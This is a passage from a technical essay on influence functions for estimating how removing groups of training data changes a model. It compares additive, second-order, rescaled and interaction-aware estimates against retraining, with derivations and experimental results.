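The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a lot. The exception was groups with negative influence on the test loss, where the estimate could overstate the improvement from removing them. Koh and colleagues reduced this error by using influence only to estimate the new parameters and then computing the loss at those parameters. This takes more computation and didn't help much with the self-loss.

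The correlations stayed high across a wide range of regularisation strengths and rose as regularisation got stronger. Koh and colleagues suggest they were so high because some property of real data may keep the errors consistent from group to group.

The choice of groups may be part of the explanation. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and most of the 1,700 came from the extremes of the influence scores. Effects that differ this much are easier to rank than the effects of ten data sources of similar size. For the self-loss, which adds up the losses on all the removed examples, even a ranking by group size would probably do well. As a precaution, Koh and colleagues drew the groups with extreme influence in three stages, so that the small groups included some with low average influence and some with high. Still, a correlation across all 1,700 groups doesn't show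 how well the sum distinguishes similar groups.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Two of their datasets contain groups that arose from the way people collected the data, which makes for a more realistic test.

The labels in CDR come from 28 labelling functions, short programs that either label a sentence or abstain. Earlier researchers produced these functions by asking people to explain their classifications in ordinary language and parsing the explanations into code. Koh and colleagues treated the sentences that each function labelled as one group. If $k$ functions labelled the same sentence, they included it in the training set $k$ times, each with weight $1/k$, so removing one function removed only $1/k$ of the sentence's total weight.

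Influence ranked the functions in the same order as retraining did, with a Spearman correlation of 1. The magnitude of a function's influence correlated with its coverage (the proportion of sentences it labels) but, surprisingly, not with its precision (the proportion of its labels that are correct). Functions that give positive labels were less precise overall because most sentences in the dataset are negative, but precision didn't correlate with influence among either the positive or the negative functions.

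Koh and colleagues suggest that a labelling function's coverage may matter more than its accuracy, but they make no causal claim, and class balance can explain the effect. Each function can give only one of the two labels, so removing a positive function with high coverage leaves the model with fewer positive examples. This makes the model worse on positive test sentences and better on negative ones. A function can therefore have a large influence on each class without doing much for the model overall, so the result is not a good reason to write broader functions and worry less about accuracy. The perfect correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the label a function gives already determines much of the order.

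MultiNLI is a harder test. Its examples are pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the second agrees with the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences. Koh and colleagues computed the influence of each of the 380 workers on the test loss, then measured the actual effects by retraining the model without each worker in turn. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. This is lower than for the constructed groups, but it's probably a better guide to real sources, because nobody selected the workers for their influence.

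The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict the worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the training set, and had negative influence. It's unclear whether these examples were harmful, because the paper contradicts itself. By its formal definition, a negative influence on test loss means that removing the examples lowers the loss, which would make them harmful. An appendix also reports that this worker lowered performance on many genres. However, the main text reports that retraining without the examples made overall performance worse, which would mean they were helpful.

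A worker's influence also depended on the genre of the test data. Workers who helped on fiction, face-to-face conversations and the 9/11 report tended to hurt on travel guides, government documents and letters, and vice versa. A ranking of workers by value therefore applies only to the test set used to produce it. These findings come from a weak model, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors that reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for a neural network built on similar vectors.

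### When the right order is enough

Only the order of the sources matters when a developer wants to find the most influential ones. A developer with 50 sources might want to choose five to inspect by hand or to test by retraining. A Spearman correlation of 0.8 is good enough for that. The ranking will misplace some sources, but retraining can then check the ones near the top.

If a publisher wants its documents removed, a developer deciding whether to drop them needs to know whether the test loss would rise by 0.01 or by 0.1. Summed influence gives at best a rough lower limit on that increase. If the predicted increase is already unacceptable, the real one is probably worse, but a small predicted increase doesn't rule out a large real one, since the sum may badly underestimate the group's effect. For data cleaning, the sum doesn't give even a rough lower limit, because the aim is to find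 groups whose removal lowers the test loss, and for these groups it may overstate the improvement.

Paying contributors in proportion to their influence requires accurate ratios between effects. In the example with five identical points, the sum makes the group five times as important as a single point, but removing the group actually has 25 times the effect of removing one point. Even if the sum ranks two contributors correctly, payments based on it could be very unfair.

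Koh and colleagues point out that the error changes direction when influence is used to predict the effect of adding data. The sum then tends to overestimate the effect, so someone using it to decide whether to buy a dataset would expect too much from the data.

### Does this carry over to neural networks?

Koh and colleagues left this question open, and the first results, from a small test in an appendix to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, were discouraging. For a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the estimates of group influence were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, a much deeper image classifier, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST, depending on group size, and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The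 appendix presents these results as preliminary and doesn't explain how the researchers formed the groups.

Their results for single examples suggest why groups would be difficult. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50, though on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, some fairly deep networks reached about 0.7 even without a regulariser. Even for the small network, the estimates were accurate only for the training examples with the most influence. When the researchers tested examples from the 30th percentile of the influence scores, the correlation fell considerably. This is a problem for the sum because a large group normally consists mostly of ordinary examples, and their errors add up along with their scores.

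But a low correlation with retraining doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is poor. The same researchers ran the test on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they examined. They then trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested removing groups instead, because the effect is larger and easier to measure.

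Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this noise matters. Two training runs on the same data give different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the target function from this randomness, divided by its variance from the choice of training subset. If a method's predictions have a Pearson correlation of $\rho$ with the average outcome of retraining, then an experiment with $R$ training runs per subset will measure

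$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}.$$

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they estimate $\nu$ at 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. $\nu$ is much lower for the language models they tested, at 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. These estimates are for random subsets that differ in many examples. Removing a single example has a smaller effect, so $\nu$ should be higher in that case. Some of the early evidence against influence functions probably reflects this noise.

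Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for large models, includes a test on GPT-2 small with only 1,024 training sequences. The researchers left out 50 sequences one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They picked the 50 sequences at random before computing any influence, so the test isn't limited to top-ranked examples.

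Bae and colleagues propose comparing the estimates with the PBRF instead of retraining. But when they removed more of the training data for a small MNIST digit network, the linear extrapolation became less accurate, and the gap between retraining from fresh weights and continuing from the trained ones widened. The PBRF leaves out this gap, so it becomes a poorer substitute for retraining as groups grow.

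Experiments that remove coherent groups from a neural network's training data and then retrain it would settle the matter, but there are still few of them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, removed groups of deliberately similar examples from six combinations of dataset and model. The sum's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero on the harder combinations. The second retraining experiment in *LoRIF* also removes groups, but it selects them by attribution rank, not by content. *GUDA* (2026) uses coherent groups, either whole image classes or artistic styles, to study diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It compares its estimates with a model retrained without one of these groups. But it makes those estimates by unlearning, which means altering a trained model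 to behave as if it had never seen the group, so it doesn't test the sum.

On this evidence, I would not expect the correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 for logistic regression to carry over to deep networks.

 

### Random test groups and coherent ones

Most evaluations of attribution methods for neural networks don't test coherent groups, because they use the linear datamodeling score, which is based on random subsets. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution methods, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the training data.

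Extending the example of the five identical points shows how much this can hide. The five points determine one parameter, and we add 100 identical points that determine a second parameter in the same way, with $x=1$, $y=1$ and $\lambda=1$. The target function is the sum of the two parameters. If we remove 52 of the 105 points at random, both the sum of influences and the actual effect depend only on how many of the original five are removed, and both increase with that number. Over many such random removals, their Spearman correlation is therefore exactly 1. Removing each set of identical points as a whole gives a very different result.

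| Points removed | Sum of influences | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 that determine the first parameter | −0.139 | −0.833 |
| All 100 that determine the second parameter | −0.010 | −0.990 |

The sum puts the two sets in the wrong order, and it predicts only about a hundredth of the effect of removing the larger one. This error never shows up in tests on the random subsets, because at least 48 of the 100 points always remain and the curvature in their direction never falls much below half its original value. A method can therefore have a high linear datamodeling score and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing whole themes or sources.

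Even work specifically about groups often uses random ones. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) draws its groups uniformly at random and compares the estimates with the PBRF instead of retraining. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) is more realistic because it removes all of a contributor's data at once. But it scores methods on random sets of contributors, so a style that many contributors share never disappears completely. The framework also includes a more direct test that retrains on subsets chosen separately for each method. Because this takes a lot of compute, it is run only for the baselines with the best linear datamodeling scores in their category, which might exclude a method that is good at coherent groups but mediocre at random ones.

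Some evidence suggests that adding up scores can sometimes work for coherent groups. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) cites earlier work on linear datamodels, which predict a model's behaviour by adding up one learned weight per training example. Researchers fit these weights to models trained on random subsets, but the predictions remained remarkably accurate for non-random subsets too. The result may not apply to influence functions, because they extrapolate from the full training set, while datamodel weights come from many retraining runs with a large part of the data missing.

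Better tests would measure the size of the effects as well as their order. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the linear datamodeling score evaluates only sums of individual scores, so it can't distinguish between models of the data that have the same scores but different interactions. The paper therefore also measures the error in predicted removal effects directly. A control group would help too. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) compares a diffusion model retrained without a semantically coherent set of artworks with one retrained without a random set of the same size. This separates the effect of losing that particular content from the change, to some degree expected in any model, that comes from training on less data.

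## Correcting for the curvature that leaves with the group

The additive estimate ignores the curvature that is removed with the group, while the Newton step accounts for it but needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. Several methods fall between the two by approximating the inverse Hessian of the remaining data without computing it from scratch.

### From the additive estimate to the Newton step

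For a number $s$ between 0 and 1, $1/(1-s) = 1 + s + s^2 + \dots$ The same expansion works for matrices:

$$(H-H_W)^{-1} = H^{-1} + H^{-1}H_W H^{-1} + H^{-1}H_W H^{-1}H_W H^{-1} + \dots$$

Multiplying by the group's gradient $g_W$ turns this into a series for the change in the parameters. The first term, $H^{-1}g_W$, is the additive estimate, which is calculated as if the group's curvature still resisted the move. Multiplying this term by $H_W$ gives the missing resistance, and multiplying the result by $H^{-1}$ gives the extra distance that the parameters move without it. Each later term corrects the previous one in the same way, and the full sum is the Newton step. With convex losses, the series converges whenever the remaining Hessian is positive definite, because the group's share of the curvature is then below 1 in every direction. The error matrix $D$ that Koh and colleagues use is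 the sum of the terms after the first, in rescaled coordinates.

In a direction where the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the first $m$ terms add up to a fraction $1-s^m$ of the Newton step.

| Group's share of the curvature | One term | Two terms | Terms needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 90% | 99% | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 75% | 7 |
| 5/6 | 17% | 31% | 26 |

A second term therefore corrects almost all of the error for a group with a modest share of the curvature, but little of it for a group that contains nearly all the data of its kind.

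Writing $H_i$ for the curvature of example $i$, we can split the second term into pairs:

$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1}H_W H^{-1}g_W = \sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in W} \nabla f^\top H^{-1}H_i H^{-1}g_j.$$

The entry for $i$ and $j$ is the extra effect of removing $j$ when the curvature of $i$ is also removed. An estimate that includes these entries is no longer a sum of one score per example.

### Second-order group influence

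In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) also stop after two terms, but with different constants. They point out that the second-order term for one example shrinks like $1/n^2$, so it is safe to ignore in a large dataset. For a group of $k$ examples it is of order $k^2/n^2$, which may be large.

Their objective is an average of losses with no separate regulariser, and they keep the total weight constant while the group fades out. Let $p = k/n$ be the group's fraction of the data. When each member has weight $1-t$, every other example has weight $1 + tp/(1-p)$. At $t=1$ this is the ordinary average loss over the remaining $n-k$ examples. They write the new minimum as $\hat\theta + t\,\theta_1 + t^2\theta_2 + \dots$, substitute it into the condition that the gradient is zero, and match the powers of $t$. With summed losses and in terms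 of removal, the result is

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1}{1-p}H^{-1}g_W, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{1-p}\left(H^{-1}H_W - pI\right)\theta_1.$$

The equation for $\theta_2$ also contains the third derivative of the loss, which they leave out. It is zero for quadratic losses, and they argue from their experiments that it is small enough for cross-entropy. Setting $t=1$ gives second-order group influence:

$$\mathcal{I}^{(2)}_f(W) = \nabla f^\top\left[\frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}g_W + \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}H_W H^{-1}g_W\right].$$

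In the plain series both constants are 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't move the minimum when there is no separate regulariser, so for quadratic losses both expansions lead to the same Newton step. They differ only when cut off early. The extra constants help when the group is a large random sample. Such a sample supplies a fraction of about $p$ of the curvature in every direction, so $\theta_2$ is close to zero and $\theta_1$ alone is nearly right. If the sample is 60% of the data, the correct factor on the additive estimate is $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$. Basu and colleagues' formula gives 2.5, whereas the plain two-term series gives 1.6.

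The second-order term measures how far the group's curvature differs from that of a random sample of the same size. In a direction where the group's share is $s$, the formula's error is a fraction $\left(\frac{s-p}{1-p}\right)^2$ of the Newton step, compared with $s^2$ for the plain series. The formula's error is smaller whenever $s$ is between $p$ and 1, as it will be in the directions that define a coherent group. In other directions, it can be much larger. If a group contains 60% of the data but supplies less than 20% of the curvature in some direction, the estimate in that direction has the wrong sign.

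The paper's main theorem estimates the effect of adding weight to the group, and reversing the sign of that estimate does not give the effect of removal. The second-order term depends on $t^2$, so it has the same sign whether the group gains or loses weight, and reversing it subtracts the correction where it should be added. The formula above agrees with the one Basu and colleagues use later in the paper to search for influential groups.

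#### Computation

Basu and colleagues solve the linear systems by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products. They solve for $H^{-1}g_W$, multiply the result by $H_W$, and solve a second system with that product as its right-hand side. For groups of up to 20% of MNIST, this took 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for the additive estimate.

With many groups, the additive estimate takes far less computation than these timings suggest, because it needs only one solve per target, while the second-order estimate needs at least one more for each group. A Newton step that applies the same iterative method to $H - H_W$ also needs only one solve per group, although it may take more iterations. The two-term series therefore saves computation mainly when it can reuse a stored $H^{-1}$ or a stored approximation to it.

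#### Results on linear models and a neural network

The experiments compare both estimates with retraining, mostly for a single misclassified test example. They use logistic regression on MNIST and on 10,000 synthetic points with five features. Some groups are random, and others come from a single class.

For random groups larger than 36% of the data on MNIST, the second-order term almost always raised the Pearson correlation with the actual effects by more than 40%. It made little difference for small random groups, but for groups of 100 to 3,500 images of one digit, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every size. We would expect this from the series, because a few thousand images of one digit are a small part of the dataset but may supply much of the curvature in some directions. A higher correlation doesn't show that the estimates had the right size, but on the synthetic data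 the second-order estimates were also close to the actual values, even with 60% of the points removed.

The method failed on a neural network with two hidden layers. Basu and colleagues added damping to the network's Hessian and removed between 10% and 50% of MNIST. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, although the second-order estimate did marginally better. A series built from the curvature at the trained parameters can't account for how that curvature changes when the parameters move far. Noise from retraining may also explain some of the failure.

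#### Searching for an influential group

With additive scores, the most influential group of $k$ examples is simply the $k$ examples with the highest scores. Once pairs matter, the best group may contain examples that are unremarkable individually. Basu and colleagues therefore give each training example a weight $w_i$ and maximise

$$c_1\, w^\top a + c_2\, w^\top B w \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights,}$$

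where $a$ holds the individual influences, $B$ holds the pair terms, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two constants from the formula. Finding the exact optimum would mean searching over subsets, so they replace the limit on the number of nonzero weights with a limit on the weights' total size and use projected gradient descent.

They tried this on 20,000 synthetic points, with groups of 10% to 30% of the data. The search found groups with higher second-order influence than groups chosen by top individual scores or at random, especially at the larger sizes. This shows that the optimisation works, but they judged the groups by the same estimate that the search maximises, without retraining, so it's still unclear whether removing those groups would change the model most.

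### Rescaling each member separately

Second-order influence gives up additivity, which is what makes it cheap to score thousands of groups or to search for the most influential one. The rescaled influence function keeps it. It takes a separate Newton step for each member, as if that example were the only one leaving, and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{R}}_f(W) = \sum_{i\in W}\nabla f^\top (H-H_i)^{-1}g_i.$$

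This looks as though it needs a new inverse for every example, but for many models it doesn't. In linear and logistic regression, an example's gradient and its curvature both lie along its feature vector $x_i$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, an identity for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this simple kind, then gives

$$(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i = \frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. In logistic regression $h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, with $\hat y_i$ the predicted probability. One therefore multiplies each influence score by $1/(1-h_i)$ and adds up the scores as before. In terms of the series, the rescaled estimate includes every power of a member's own curvature and leaves out every term that combines two members. For squared error it equals the sum of the exact single effects.

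*Rescaled Influence Functions* presented the idea as new in 2025, but Rubinstein and Hopkins have since listed several recent works that use the same kind of correction. In one of these, *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues point out that the usual justification for influence functions assumes far fewer parameters than observations.

That assumption matters because the leverages in such a model add up to at most $d$, the number of features. Their average is therefore at most $d/n$, and the correction is negligible when there are many examples per feature. *Rescaled Influence Functions* uses datasets chosen to cover a wide range of $d/n$ and fits a logistic regression to each, mostly on features from a frozen neural network.

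| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples | Largest possible average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Enron | Spam or not | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| DogFish | Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1 |

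On every dataset except IMDB, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and retrained. Their groups and target functions were much like those of Koh and colleagues, and the additive estimate was again usually too small. The rescaled estimate was close to the actual effect in nearly every case and agreed with the Newton step, though it was less accurate on ESC-50. Rescaling added negligible running time.

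On IMDB, with the features held fixed, the two estimates were nearly the same when there were many examples. As the number of examples fell, the additive estimate got steadily worse, while the rescaled one stayed accurate for longer. On DogFish, strengthening the regularisation brought the two estimates closer until they agreed, because regularisation lowers every example's leverage.

The rescaling factors also help explain why Koh and colleagues found such high correlations between summed influence and actual effects. If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies all the scores by about the same number and barely changes the order of the groups. On CatDog, the factors varied with the method of choosing groups, and the additive estimate put some groups in the wrong order, but the rescaled estimate still ranked them well.

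Another experiment used data poisoning, which means adding training examples to corrupt a model. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image from AutoTruck, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data. They estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The additive estimate was often much too small, so a defender relying on it could overlook the poisoned image. The rescaled estimate was much closer. However, the test involves only one bad example at a time, and an attacker who added several copies could probably hide them through masking. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't recommend the method as a general defence.

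### Why similar members are a problem

Rescaling corrects for an example's own curvature but assumes that all the other members are still in the training set. Whether this matters depends on how much their curvature overlaps. Take a linear regression and two examples with a leverage of 0.3 each and the same prediction error. If their overlap (the off-diagonal entry of the matrix $M$ from the exact formula) is $m$, the correct factor for removing both is

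$$\frac{1}{1-0.3-m}.$$

When the examples constrain unrelated directions, $m=0$ and the factor is 1.43, which is exactly what rescaling gives. When they are duplicates, $m=0.3$ and the factor is 2.5, but rescaling still gives 1.43. Rescaling is almost as far off for near-duplicates, where an overlap of $m=0.28$ gives a factor of 2.38.

The main theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* makes this condition explicit. For convex losses, let $\delta$ be the largest overlap between the curvatures of any two examples, and $C_R$ the largest rescaling factor of any example. For groups of $k \le 1/(2\delta C_R)$ examples, the predicted changes in a target that is linear in the parameters differ between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step by at most

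$$k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)\,(\varepsilon + C_R C_\ell\,\delta).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the overlap between one example's curvature and another's gradient, $C_\ell$ bounds the size of the gradients, and $\eta$ bounds how strongly the target depends on the direction of any one example. If the members have nothing in common, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero and the two estimates are identical.

Random vectors with many features are usually close to perpendicular, so their overlaps are small. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the theorem covers groups of up to roughly $n/\sqrt d$ examples. With 10,000 examples and 400 features, that is about 500, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier theorem about ordinary influence functions applies only up to about $n/d^2$, which here is less than one example.

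For the five identical points from earlier, $\delta = 1/6$ and $C_R = 1.2$, so the limit on $k$ is 2.5. The theorem covers removing two of them but not all five.

### A second rescaling, and the error rates

Rescaling the members one by one is inaccurate for large random groups, even when no two members are alike. Each overlap between two members is tiny, but there are about $k^2$ of them, and together they lower the curvature by a fraction of about $p$ in every direction. The rescaling doesn't account for this loss because an example's leverage depends only on its own curvature.

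Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for the curvature that leaves with the group by multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$, and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function. This factor equals $1/(1-p)$, which also appears in Basu and colleagues' first-order term. For a fixed group size, the estimate is still a sum of individual scores.

They then worked out how far each estimate of the parameters is from the Newton step, in the same Gaussian logistic regression for which they derived the Newton step's own error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distances grow no faster than these rates:

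| Estimate | Average over random groups | Worst group of size $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Rescaled | $(kd+k^{3/2}d^{1/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Doubly rescaled | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |

The first rescaling removes the term $k^{1/2}d^{3/2}$, which dominates when there are many more features than removed examples. The second removes $k^{3/2}d^{1/2}$, which dominates for random groups when there are many more removed examples than features. After both rescalings, the estimate is no farther from the Newton step, up to logarithms, than the Newton step is from the retrained model, so replacing the estimate with a Newton step would gain little.

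Two experiments with random removals support this, one on 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features and the other on IMDB. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two, especially for larger groups.

As before, $k$ and $d$ must be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The proofs also assume that there is no regulariser and that the best model for the whole population has parameters of a fixed size, but they don't require the labels to follow a logistic model. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates for larger random groups but have not proved them. The rates describe only the length of the error, and a target function may be especially sensitive to error in one direction.

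Even the worst group in the table supplies only a tiny share of the curvature in any direction, because the features are independent Gaussians and so few examples are removed. Its column therefore doesn't show that rescaling is safe for every group, and the theorem doesn't cover a set of documents that contains most of the training data on its subject.

### The five points under each estimate

The five identical points are a group of this kind. They supply 5/6 of the curvature in their direction, and each has a leverage of 1/6. Two of the estimates use the group's fraction of the dataset. When we remove all five points, that fraction is 1, so both formulas divide by zero. We can avoid this by treating the regulariser as a sixth example with $x=1$ and $y=0$, which leaves the objective unchanged. For the last column of the table, we add 994 examples that affect only a second parameter.

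| Estimate | Factor on the additive estimate | 6 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $1$ | −0.139 | −0.139 |
| Rescaled | $1/(1-h)$ | −0.167 | −0.167 |
| Doubly rescaled | $1/[(1-p)(1-h)]$ | −1.000 | −0.168 |
| Two-term series | $1+s$ | −0.255 | −0.255 |
| Second-order group influence | $(1-2p+s)/(1-p)^2$ | −0.833 | −0.256 |
| Newton step | $1/(1-s)$ | −0.833 | −0.833 |
| Actual effect | | −0.833 | −0.833 |

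Second-order group influence is exact with six examples because all six have the same curvature, so the group's share of the curvature equals its share of the data. The doubly rescaled estimate overshoots because its two factors partly correct for the same loss of curvature. Adding the 994 unrelated examples doesn't change the actual effect, but it lowers $p$ to 0.005, which almost eliminates both corrections. The same could happen with a theme that makes up 0.5% of a corpus if hardly any other documents cover it.

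The two-term series does better than rescaling in this example, but worse when the group's members have nothing in common. Suppose that each of five examples determines its own parameter, and that the regulariser is weak enough for each example to have a leverage of 5/6. The correct factor is again 6. Rescaling gives exactly 6, while the two-term series still gives 1.83.

The Newton step is right in both cases. To limit computation, one could use rescaled scores to choose a few dozen groups and then compute a Newton step only for those, but a group of near-duplicates may score too low to be chosen.

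## Correcting for interactions between members of a group

The Newton step and its approximations correct the predicted change in the parameters. The other part of the Newton–influence gap arises because influence uses a linear approximation of the target function, although a test loss is curved. Heo and colleagues keep the additive estimate of the parameter change but expand the target to second order, which adds a term for every pair of group members.

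### A term for every pair

Let $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$ be the predicted change in the parameters when example $i$ is removed, and $u_W$ the sum of these changes over the group. Let $H_f = \nabla^2 f(\hat\theta)$ be the curvature of the target function, as opposed to the curvature $H$ of the training objective. The second-order expansion is

$$f(\hat\theta + u_W) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla f^\top u_W + \tfrac12\, u_W^\top H_f\, u_W.$$

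The first term is the additive estimate. Writing $u_W$ as a sum in the second term gives the interaction-aware estimate:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{int}}_f(W) = \sum_{i\in W}\mathcal{I}_f(i) + \tfrac12\sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in W}\kappa_{ij}, \qquad \kappa_{ij} = u_i^\top H_f\, u_j.$$

Each pair of different members appears twice in the double sum, so the pair contributes $\kappa_{ij}$ in total. The terms with $i=j$ correct each member's own effect and appear even in a group of one.

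Suppose the target is a test loss with slope 1 and curvature 10 in a single parameter, and that removing either of two examples moves the parameter by 0.1. Removing one example raises the loss by $0.1 + \tfrac12\cdot 10\cdot 0.1^2 = 0.15$. Removing both moves the parameter by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.4, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the single effects. The pair term, $0.1\cdot 10\cdot 0.1 = 0.1$, accounts for this difference. If removing the second example moved the parameter by $-0.1$ instead, the single effects would be 0.15 and $-0.05$, which sum to 0.1. But removing both would leave the parameter and the loss unchanged, and adding the pair term of $-0.1$ gives the correct estimate of zero.

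A positive pair term therefore means that the loss after removing both examples is higher than you would expect from their separate effects, and a negative one means it is lower. If the examples are added instead, the parameters move the other way, so the linear term changes sign. The pair term doesn't, because reversing both moves leaves their product unchanged. If the pair term is positive, adding both examples therefore helps less than the sum of their separate benefits, so they are partly redundant. If it is negative, they complement each other.

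For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive an explicit formula:

$$\kappa_{ij} = (\hat y_i - y_i)(\hat y_j - y_j)\; x_i^\top M\, x_j, \qquad M = H^{-1}H_f H^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y_i$ is the label, 0 or 1. The prediction error $\hat y_i - y_i$ is negative for examples of class 1 and positive for examples of class 0, so the product of two errors is positive for two examples of the same class and negative for two of different classes. The last factor measures how similar their features are. Two similar spam emails are therefore redundant, while a spam email and a legitimate one that closely resembles it are complementary, because together they help locate the decision boundary. Examples that the model fits almost perfectly have errors close to zero, so they barely interact with other examples.

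For neural networks, the formula has the same structure but uses the derivatives of the network's outputs instead of the features. Heo and colleagues averaged the pair terms for each pair of classes in three image classifiers. As the formula predicts, the averages were highest for images of the same class and lowest for images of different classes that look alike. However, a network's test loss may curve downwards in some directions. Two examples that push the model the same way along such a direction have a negative pair term, so the term's sign indicates redundancy less reliably than in logistic regression.

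The correction doesn't account for the training curvature that is lost when the group is removed. In the example of the five identical points, the target was the parameter itself, which has no curvature, so every pair term is zero and the estimate remains one sixth of the actual effect. If the target is instead the loss on a test point identical to the training points, removing all five raises that loss by 0.486. The additive estimate is 0.023, and the pair terms raise it only to 0.033.

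The same limitation applies when the only document that states a fact appears twice. Each copy has a small $u_i$ because $H$ still includes the other copy's curvature. The pair term is a product of these changes, so it is also small. The estimator detects redundancy in how examples affect a curved target, but not the redundancy that makes their individual influences small.

Koh and colleagues had already computed the loss at the parameters predicted by influence, which includes the target's full curvature rather than only a quadratic approximation. But the quadratic version separates into terms for pairs of examples, so one can calculate how much a candidate adds to a set already chosen.

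### Testing the estimate by retraining

Heo and colleagues tested the estimator on six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression and a small multilayer network on MNIST, the same kind of network on FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and on two regression datasets (concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms), and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

For each combination, they formed 50 groups. They started each group with a random training example and added the examples whose model outputs were most similar to that example's, up to a total of 400, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

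The interaction-aware estimate had the highest Spearman correlation with the actual effects in all six cases, improving on the additive estimate by up to 0.67. With 50 groups, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.14 in either direction, so a difference of 0.67 is unlikely to be noise. Summed scores from TRAK and from TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training, did about as well as summed influence.

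Basu and colleagues' second-order correction, which uses the curvature of the training loss, gave unstable results. Adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

The choice of target may have favoured the pair terms. At the end of training, the gradient of the training objective is close to zero. If the test data resemble the training data and the model hasn't overfitted much, the gradient of the average test loss should be small too. The linear term is then small, and curvature accounts for more of the effect. For a single test example or specific behaviour, the gradient needn't be small, so the pair terms might improve the estimate less.

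These groups are also coherent only in that their members have similar outputs. A confident classifier gives nearly the same output for thousands of images of one class, so 400 images with similar outputs needn't look alike or share a theme beyond their class. Because 400 images are less than 1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, removing them leaves plenty of similar data in the training set, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when most of the data of one kind is removed. The only reported results are rank correlations, so we can't tell whether the predicted effects had the right size.

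### Choosing instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B

To select training data, Heo and colleagues start from an empty set $S$ and repeatedly add the candidate $j$ with the lowest score

$$-\nabla f^\top u_j \;+\; u_S^\top H_f\, u_j \;+\; \tfrac12\, u_j^\top H_f\, u_j,$$

where $f$ is a loss and $u_S$ is the sum of $u_i$ over the examples chosen so far. The first term is the candidate's predicted effect on its own. The second is its interaction with the chosen examples, so a candidate that resembles them has to offer more to be worth adding. After each choice, only $u_S$ needs updating.

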